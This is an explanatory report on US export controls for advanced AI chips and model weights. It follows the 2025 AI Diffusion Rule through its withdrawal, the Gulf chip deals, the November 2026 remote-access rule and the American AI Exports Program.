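# US export policy and sovereign AI: the AI Diffusion Rule and American AI exports

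## January 2025: what the AI Diffusion Rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation on the worldwide sale of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have capped the number of chips that most countries could import, and it added an export control on the most powerful privately held AI models. BIS never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would formalize the rescission in a later notice.

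### Chips, licences and sovereign AI

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers adjusted during training to improve its outputs, and anyone who has them can run the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months. A government that wants to influence who has advanced AI can therefore target both the chips, which are physical and countable, and the weights, which anyone with a copy can send across the world in moments.

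An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or company, or for a particular use. Exporters apply for US licences to BIS, which announces in advance how it will treat each class of application. Under a "presumption of approval" it expects to approve the application, under a "presumption of denial" it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, and under a "policy of denial" it refuses. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets stated conditions. US jurisdiction also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

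The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used these powers against advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From then on, exporters needed a licence to send such chips, or the machines that make them, to China. BIS feared that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries of concern and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operated, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on. These measures aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from particular places, whereas the Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips going almost anywhere.

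The AI Diffusion Rule affected what governments call sovereign AI, which is AI that a country can build, run or govern under its own control. The term has no settled meaning. It can mean owning the data centre and its chips, training a national model, or only having legal authority over whoever runs the system. The first two require many advanced chips, which in January 2025 were subject to American export law.

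### What the rule was for

In the preamble to the rule's formal text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by arguing that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and improve military planning. It argued that every export of chips or model weights raised the chance of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was honest and the country friendly. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places the earlier controls did not cover. BIS also saw drawbacks in refusing to sell, because foreign firms would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and American developers might need large data centres abroad to keep their lead.

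The rule was meant to let the technology spread in stages. The largest clusters and the most advanced weights would stay in the United States, in close allies or in facilities under strict security, so that officials could study each generation of models before it spread further. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated the commercial aim more bluntly, calling it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Critics thought the caps would do the opposite by driving rejected buyers to Chinese suppliers.

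The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 as an interim final rule, so it took legal effect while the agency was still collecting comments. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, and data-centre operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of the heaviest security conditions. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists 67 public comments.

### Three groups of countries

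The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement to different degrees depending on the country. Eighteen allies and partners got the easiest terms. Five were in the Asia-Pacific region (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand), and ten were in the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). The others were Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom. The remaining 17 EU members, including Poland, faced stricter terms, so the rule treated countries within the EU's single market differently.

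BIS gave two criteria for the list. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further shared security interests. Outsiders cannot easily check either one. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the eighteen countries more simply, as the allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China.

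The White House told these countries that no restrictions applied to them, but buyers there still faced a few conditions. A buyer had to sign a one-time certification that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the list, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's cumulative purchases reached roughly 16,000 top-end chips, the exporter had to file that certification with BIS. The buyer had to be headquartered as well as located in a listed country, so a Polish company's subsidiary in Berlin could not use the exception.

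The most restricted destinations were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, a group in the export regulations that includes China and Russia. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to these destinations, whatever the quantity.

All other countries fell into a very large middle tier and had little in common. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an Indian defence institute's analysis, noted that Singapore was in the same tier as Yemen. Countries in this tier could improve their terms but could not expect to join the eighteen. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank, compared them to passengers who may upgrade to business class but never to first.

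### Counting chips

The limits for the middle group were not in numbers of chips, since chips differ and improve. BIS used total processing performance (TPP), which it had defined in its earlier controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each of these as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The rate must be for "dense" calculations, without the shortcuts that some chips take when many of the numbers are zero.

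The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. IFP, an American think tank, describes it as a previous-generation chip that still powers some of the largest American data centres. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, which matches the figure in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, a proposed set of definitions for AI controls. The worldwide licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high enough performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold.

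Dividing the rule's limits by 15,840 gives roughly the official chip counts. The ceilings for approved companies are exact multiples of 15,825, so BIS probably set them by multiplying round numbers of chips by that slightly lower figure for the H100.

| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in TPP | H100s | Uses up the national allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26,900,000 per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
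| Ordinary licence | 790,000,000 per country, 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after a government agreement | up to 1,580,000,000 per country | about 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633,000,000 per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |

### The routes for everyone else

The small-order exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. The exporter could ship once the buyer had certified that it had not passed its yearly limit and the exporter had sent BIS a copy of the certification. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get around it by splitting an order among subsidiaries. The exporter also had to ship directly to the owner, without a distributor, and had to notify BIS before shipments of about 200 H100s or more. The White House expected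 the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fit under this exception. That may well have been right, but even if most orders are small, a few very large buyers can account for most of the computing power.

Exporters needed an ordinary licence to ship above that limit. They had to attach a real purchase order to each application, which prevented them from reserving quota speculatively. BIS would presume approval until the licences it had granted for a country reached 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. This figure was the total for 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every country in the group, whatever its size or wealth. A government could raise its country's allocation by up to 100 per cent by giving Washington assurances about protecting the technology.

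The third route, by far the largest, was for companies that BIS had vetted. A "validated end user" is a foreign buyer whom American exporters may supply without applying for a licence each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported in October 2024 that BIS was opening this existing scheme to data centres, subject to a review of their customers and security. The Diffusion Rule split the data-centre approval into two kinds. National status allowed a company from any country outside the arms-embargoed group to build in one named country, up to the quarterly ceiling in the table. Universal status, open only to companies from the United States and the eighteen, allowed a company to build almost anywhere under a single approval.

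BIS set the national ceilings about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling. The cap of 50,000 chips per country is therefore a little misleading, because one approved company could eventually hold more than six times as many, and none of them would count against the cap. BIS wrote that the allocations were partly meant to encourage buyers to seek approval, and the limits were much tighter for buyers that did not.

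### Cloud companies and their conditions

The big American cloud companies needed universal status, which limited where they could put their AI computing power. They had to keep at least half of it in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter in countries outside the United States and the eighteen, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in that middle group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, so if three countries had hosted the maximum, a fourth could have hosted only 40,000.

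Those 70,000 chips are more than all the unvetted buyers in a middle-group country combined could obtain under the basic allocation. A country could therefore host a lot of computing power but own little of it. Whether that counts as sovereign AI depends on what its government means by the phrase.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the rule's operative text, which devotes many pages to the security conditions for both kinds of approval. Data centres had to meet the standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators had to run guard patrols around the clock or install an intrusion-detection system with a fifteen-minute response time. They also had to vet staff for ties to the governments of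 China and other embargoed countries, remove any dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from those countries, and account to BIS for their chips twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would prove that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

An approved company also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the rule's compute threshold outside the United States and the eighteen countries, or to rent out chips for such training to a customer from elsewhere. Running finished models for foreign customers remained legal.

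### The control on model weights

The threshold was 10^26 operations, counted over all of a model's training. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability because the two generally rise together, but it conceded that better measures might emerge. In its worked example, a simple network with N weights needs 2N operations to produce an output for each piece of training data and another 4N to work out the corrections to its weights, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from.

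BIS also anticipated that a developer could avoid the full count by training a small model on the outputs of a large one and reporting only the small model's operations. If more than a tenth of the training used data from a single unpublished model, the developer had to add that model's operations to the total.

Above the threshold, sending closed (unpublished) weights abroad required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the United States and the eighteen listed allies. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American jurisdiction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), companies from the United States and the listed allies could place their weights without a licence in any country outside the arms-embargoed group, provided the facility met the security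 conditions. An American developer could therefore serve its best model from a data centre in Warsaw, but it needed a licence to give the weights to a Polish company, and BIS expected to refuse it.

BIS exempted published weights on the ground that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small firms outweighed the risks. Developers could also build on published models freely, within a limit on extra training. BIS stated this limit inconsistently, as 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble and 2.5 × 10^25 in the control entry, or a quarter of a reference amount if that was higher. The exemption for any closed model no more capable than the best published one was more important, because the control would have shrunk each time someone, in China or elsewhere, released a stronger open model. It made sense not to restrict what anyone could download, but the exemption let foreign developers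 partly determine the reach of an American export control.

The Diplomat interpreted the framework as a whole as an attempt to restrict frontier models to the United States and a select group of allies. That is a fair description of the rules for approved data centres, but the national allocation was less restrictive. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations, unless BIS had written a condition against it into the licences. Training would have taken about 23 days at peak speed, or about two months at a more realistic 40 per cent of peak. Keeping up as the leading companies built far larger clusters would have been harder.

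### A Polish company buys chips

A company based in Warsaw with no foreign parent could, for example, order 1,000 H100s without a licence, because the order's total of 15.84 million TPP is well within the small-order limit. The company would sign its certification and the exporter would notify BIS. The order would not count against Poland's national allocation, and the company could buy almost 700 more H100s that year on the same terms.

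An order for 10,000 chips comes to 158.4 million TPP, about six times the small-order limit, so the exporter needs a licence. BIS presumes it will grant one while Poland's allocation has enough left to cover the order. The order uses about a fifth of Poland's allocation through the end of 2027. Five such orders would total 792 million TPP, slightly over the cap, so the fifth buyer would have to reduce its order or persuade the Polish government to negotiate a larger allocation.

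An order of 100,000 chips, or 1.584 billion TPP, is too large for the ordinary licence. It is double Poland's basic allocation. Even if that allocation were raised to its maximum of 1.58 billion and nobody else in the country bought chips, the order would exceed it by about 250 chips. The company would have to become a national validated end user, which required audits, staff vetting and windowless server rooms. It would also have to wait, because the ceiling for approved companies did not reach about 100,000 H100s until the last quarter of 2025, and comfortably exceeded that number at the start of 2026. The rule was inconsistent on whether the Polish government had to sign anything first. One passage made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of national status, while another provided only that Washington might seek assurances.

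The Polish company could instead rent chips from an American cloud provider. A provider with universal status could install chips in Poland under its own approval, as long as they made up no more than 7 per cent of its worldwide total. The company could use them to run any model and train smaller ones, but the provider needed BIS's permission to let it train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

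## May 2025 to November 2026: from the rule's withdrawal to new chip controls

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply with it. Chip makers, cloud companies and foreign governments had criticized the rule for the previous four months.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objected on the day BIS issued the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret. He argued that it would control hardware already common in gaming computers without improving American security. A week earlier, Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at the cloud company Oracle, had written on the company's blog that the draft rule would shrink the chip market open to American firms by 80 per cent and hand it to China.

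The rule's defenders replied that China had few chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, President Trump's appointee to run BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. If he was right, buyers who hit the caps in 2025 could not have bought many Chinese chips instead. The objection is stronger for later years, because caps lasting through 2027 would have given Huawei a reason to expand and customers who could not get enough American chips.

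Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a narrower objection in February 2025. He supported strict security standards for data centres abroad but opposed numerical caps on friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. He argued that customers there would hesitate to build on American technology if they could not count on getting more of it. The approved-company route partly addressed this concern, since Microsoft could have used it to install chips outside the national allocations. But the 7 per cent limit per country would still have tied its growth in Poland to its growth elsewhere.

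The European Union objected that the rule treated its members differently. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, issued a joint statement on 13 January 2025 calling the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Poland, a NATO member, protested that it ranked below its western neighbours. BIS's general answer was that chips could be diverted from friendly countries too, and that a government could double its allocation by giving assurances. That may justify some checks on Poland, but it does not explain why Poland faced more than Finland did.

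Anthropic, an American AI developer, defended the rule in a position paper of 30 April 2025 but wanted BIS to lower the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s, which smugglers could exploit by spreading purchases across several companies. As evidence of smuggling, it cited people who had hidden chips in a false pregnancy bump or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated soon afterwards that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to be a good basis for setting a cap, but even 10,000 chips are enough for a large data centre.

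Defenders also worried about remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and American law did not treat the rental as an export. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe the Diffusion Rule as a limited step towards closing this gap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* was more favourable about purchases, concluding that the rule and a companion measure on chip factories closed most of the loopholes that let Chinese firms obtain chips through third parties. BIS also aimed to keep the largest clusters in the United States and close allies, which neither better customs checks nor customer vetting would have achieved.

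### A rule on the books but not enforced

BIS agreed with the objectors, saying the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon. It promised a replacement, which the law firm O'Melveny expected to rest on negotiations with individual countries. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on suspicious buyers. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach US export law, because it thought Huawei had probably made them in violation of US controls, Mondaq reported.

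Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, while exporters relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this promise was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn new regulations. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, expected the finding to have little practical effect.

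The unrepealed text caused a more serious problem with a 2023 licence requirement, which covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and any other company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The law firm Hogan Lovells explained that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, compliance staff at chip distributors began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

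An anonymous paper headed "The floodgates have quietly opened" reached Washington officials at the end of May 2026. On 31 May BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS had stopped enforcing only the controls based on a chip's destination, and only for deals that did not involve companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Data centres could keep using chips they had already received.

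Nobody has established how many chips went through the gap. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters wrote that the guidance suggested Nvidia's best chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. According to Quartz (2026), a single unnamed source in the chip supply chain told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, blamed BIS for partially suspending the controls when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The two positions are compatible, because a requirement can remain law while exporters reasonably doubt that anyone will enforce it.

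### Chips for the Gulf

Washington negotiated separately with the richest buyers. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had needed licences for advanced chips under earlier rules since October 2023, and they still needed them after the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn. But the withdrawal removed the caps that would have limited what Washington could offer them.

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI campus there with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. American cloud companies would receive 400,000 of them and the Emirati company G42 the other 100,000. In one year G42 would receive twice as many chips as the Diffusion Rule's basic national allocation allowed a country over three years,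 and each chip would be several times as powerful as an H100. In return, the Emirates promised to align their national security regulations with America's, prevent the chips from being diverted, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced in the same week that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips as a first step towards several hundred thousand. Licences followed slowly, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These approvals were much smaller than the totals announced in May, and they let Washington check each buyer's conduct before approving more.

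Qatar reached its own arrangement in November 2026, for up to 300,000 chips through 2028. Its national company may receive 100,000 of them, or a third of the total, while the preliminary Emirati agreement set aside a fifth for G42.

In January 2026, BIS also eased its terms for China by replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

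### The draft of early 2026

The administration then came close to reviving worldwide licensing. According to press accounts in early March 2026, a draft rule would again have required American permission to send advanced chips to any country, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. Exports of up to about 1,000 GB300s would have faced a fairly simple review. Buyers of larger clusters would have had to seek clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to admit American inspectors. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, that country's government would have had to give security assurances and make matching investments in American AI.

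The draft resembled the Diffusion Rule in its reach but set no fixed limit for each country. A country could have bought as much as Washington would agree to, if it could afford the investment. This would have extended the Emirati bargain to other countries, and it suited Gulf states with large sovereign wealth funds much better than Poland or India. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it.

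### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

BIS eventually released a narrower replacement on 16 November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register (91 FR 74970), and BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule. Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

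The new rule's main control concerns remote access. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule mostly keeps that interpretation and regulates the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the control to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson described it as covering data centres inside embargoed countries. BIS will decide applications case by case.

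"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. That is less than half of what one buyer could have obtained each year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered the old control on model weights. The threshold therefore covers far more than the training of leading models, including clusters that Chinese companies rent to run or adapt finished models. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it did not consider them a comparable threat.

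Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add together the computing power they rent to Chinese companies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work as one system. Two linked sites in Malaysia that each rented 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together provide 12.67 million TPP and exceed the threshold, although each alone would be well below it. Covered American chips count even inside a foreign-made server. The control still applies after the chips are delivered, so an operator that later takes on enough Chinese customers to exceed the threshold must then obtain a licence. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

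BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore bring H100s into Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips. Both companies need a licence under the remote-access control if they rent enough of these chips to Chinese companies.

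The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, the national allocations that depended on it, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for companies that use advanced chips in manufacturing. It also kept its worldwide jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can still regulate a chip from a Taiwanese factory wherever it goes. BIS tightened the older companion measure for chip factories and packagers. They must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is based in a country subject to a licence requirement.

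| Matter | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule in force since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing a licence | All, with exceptions for 18 allies and small orders | Those covered before 2025, plus five more |
| National caps | About 50,000 H100s for most countries, 2025 to 2027 | None |
| American cloud companies | Half of their AI computing power at home, and at most 7 per cent in any one middle-group country | No such shares; exempt from the five-country licence, with reporting |
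| Renting chips to companies from embargoed countries | Approved operators needed permission for the largest training runs | Licence above about 758 H100s, for training or running models |
| Data-centre security | Detailed standards for approved companies | Checks on customers and their owners |
| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 training operations | Control repealed |

Under the Diffusion Rule, the Warsaw company that wanted 100,000 H100s had faced the same terms as a company in Kuala Lumpur. The Warsaw company would now need neither a licence nor a share of a Polish allocation, as long as it did not rent too many of the chips to Chinese firms, while the Kuala Lumpur company would need a licence for even one H100.

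### Early reactions

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule an important step against loopholes that China had used for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The House had already passed a bill to give the government broader power over remote access, which industry groups and foreign governments resisted, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

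Some early critics objected to how the administration made the rule. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS's licensing officers must nevertheless apply it. Morrison Foerster's lawyers objected on legal grounds, calling some of the rule's assertions about past rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". BIS defends the remote-access control as a "logical extension" of existing law, since the same Chinese companies already need a licence to receive the chips. That is a good argument for the policy, but it does not settle whether data centres broke the law by renting chips to them while BIS was advising that cloud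 access was not an export.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported that Singapore's government defended the country's reputation as "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

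Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, identified projects that rely on Chinese demand as the most exposed. The government told operators to comply with the US rules. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would refuse similar limits on Chinese investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The November rule's main provisions restrict advanced chips going into Malaysia and the customers who use them there. They contain no such condition on exports,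 so Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation or may have misunderstood the rule. On 6 December he said that talks were continuing and that a common position among South-East Asian countries would strengthen their case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

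## July 2025 to November 2026: promoting the American AI stack

On 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its new chip rule, another part of the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI systems American officials will promote abroad. This export-promotion policy dates from July 2025, two months after BIS announced it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. It centres on "full-stack" packages, in which companies sell all the layers of an AI system together, from chips to applications.

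### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. One of its goals was to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" (quoted in Brookings, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). According to the news site MeriTalk, the Plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on export packages for American allies. The Plan argued that countries unable to get American AI would turn to America's rivals, a point critics had also made about the Diffusion Rule's caps.

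The same chapter called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. It recommended that officials explore ways to verify a chip's location, so they could tell if it had reached a country of concern. It also recommended that Commerce work with intelligence agencies to trace diverted chips, and check more often on buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS had no officer. Stricter enforcement can support exports, since officials can approve a large sale more comfortably if they can find the chips afterwards. But extra checks also make an American package slower to deliver and less attractive to buyers.

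### Executive Order 14320

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on the day the Plan came out. It told Commerce to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from consortia, which are groups of companies that bid together. Commerce restated the order's terms in a request for comment in the Federal Register. A package must cover five layers:

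1. AI hardware such as chips and servers, with data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. Security for those models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as education, healthcare or farming

Each proposal must also name target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, list the federal help requested, and comply with export controls.

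The Secretary of Commerce selects the packages after consulting the secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which the Secretary of State chairs, then coordinates federal financing for the packages. Three agencies hold the main tools. The Export-Import Bank makes and guarantees loans. The International Development Finance Corporation can buy equity, co-finance projects, guarantee credit and insure investors against political risk. The Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies and technical assistance. The order requires these agencies to use their tools for the chosen packages as far as the law allows, but an executive order cannot appropriate money. The packages therefore compete with other projects for existing funds.

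### From launch to call for proposals

Commerce launched the programme on 21 October 2025, according to the *Press Releases* of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes exports. That was the last of the 90 days the order had allowed, a deadline Abrams notes in *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, written for the law firm Steptoe. The launch settled few details. Commerce's request for comment contained 28 questions, including such basic ones as whether foreign companies could take part and whether a consortium needed a leader. Commerce extended the comment period at industry's request and received 238 comments, compared with 67 on the Diffusion Rule.

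FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) welcomed the programme as a chance for the United States to "cement its lead over China". IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* pointed out that the government had not said what counted as an export. A company could sell chips to a foreign buyer, or keep the chips and run a cloud service for that buyer. IFP preferred the cloud service for countries that are not close allies, because it is quicker to set up, more secure and harder for the customer to leave. Commerce eventually allowed both. The think tank CNAS (2025) wanted the government to fund only strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

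The administration expanded the programme before accepting any applications. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), it announced a National Champions Initiative at the summit in February 2026 to include partner countries' leading AI companies in packages for those countries. It also announced the US Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services. The Treasury was starting a World Bank fund to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI, and the Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation, the State Department and the Small Business Administration had new financing programmes. A government standards body would work on common standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

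The State Department separately runs Pax Silica, a group of partner countries it set up in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. In June 2026, Washington announced new initiatives to extend it (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Membership has not exempted countries from chip controls. Singapore was among the first signatories, but BIS added a licence requirement for it and four other countries in November 2026. The export programme's eligibility rules also give Pax Silica members no preference.

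Commerce opened the call for proposals on 1 April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout until then as delayed and sometimes confused. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) had said in March that the call would cover both standing full-stack consortia and consortia formed for a single deal. The formal notice covered only standing consortia and left single-deal consortia for later.

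### Who may join a consortium

Commerce set the eligibility terms in that notice, published in the Federal Register (2026). A consortium can have any number of members and any legal form, but the largest supplier in each layer, by value, must belong to it. One company, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and deals with the government. This company must be American, have no foreign parent, and affirm that it has sold abroad and can manage delivery in several countries. The limits on other suppliers depend on the layer.

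| Layer | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Hardware, cloud and networking | US content should be at least 51 per cent of the value |
| Data, security and applications | Foreign members allowed, unless they are based in, or majority-owned from, a country of concern |
| Models | The owner of the model must be at least 51 per cent American-owned and controlled, with an exception for some open-weight models |

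Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners in any layer. For hardware, Commerce also asks applicants to disclose products from such companies, so a Chinese-made component does not appear to disqualify a package automatically.

US content means the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. If the hardware in a package is worth $100 million, American manufacturing should account for at least $51 million. That threshold is hard to meet for a system built around chips made in Taiwan, which may be why Commerce made it flexible. Commerce can still choose a package that falls short, and meeting the threshold does not guarantee selection.

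The exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lets an American company build a package around a foreign model if the company handles deployment, security and support. The company could use an open model from a French developer, but not from a Chinese one.

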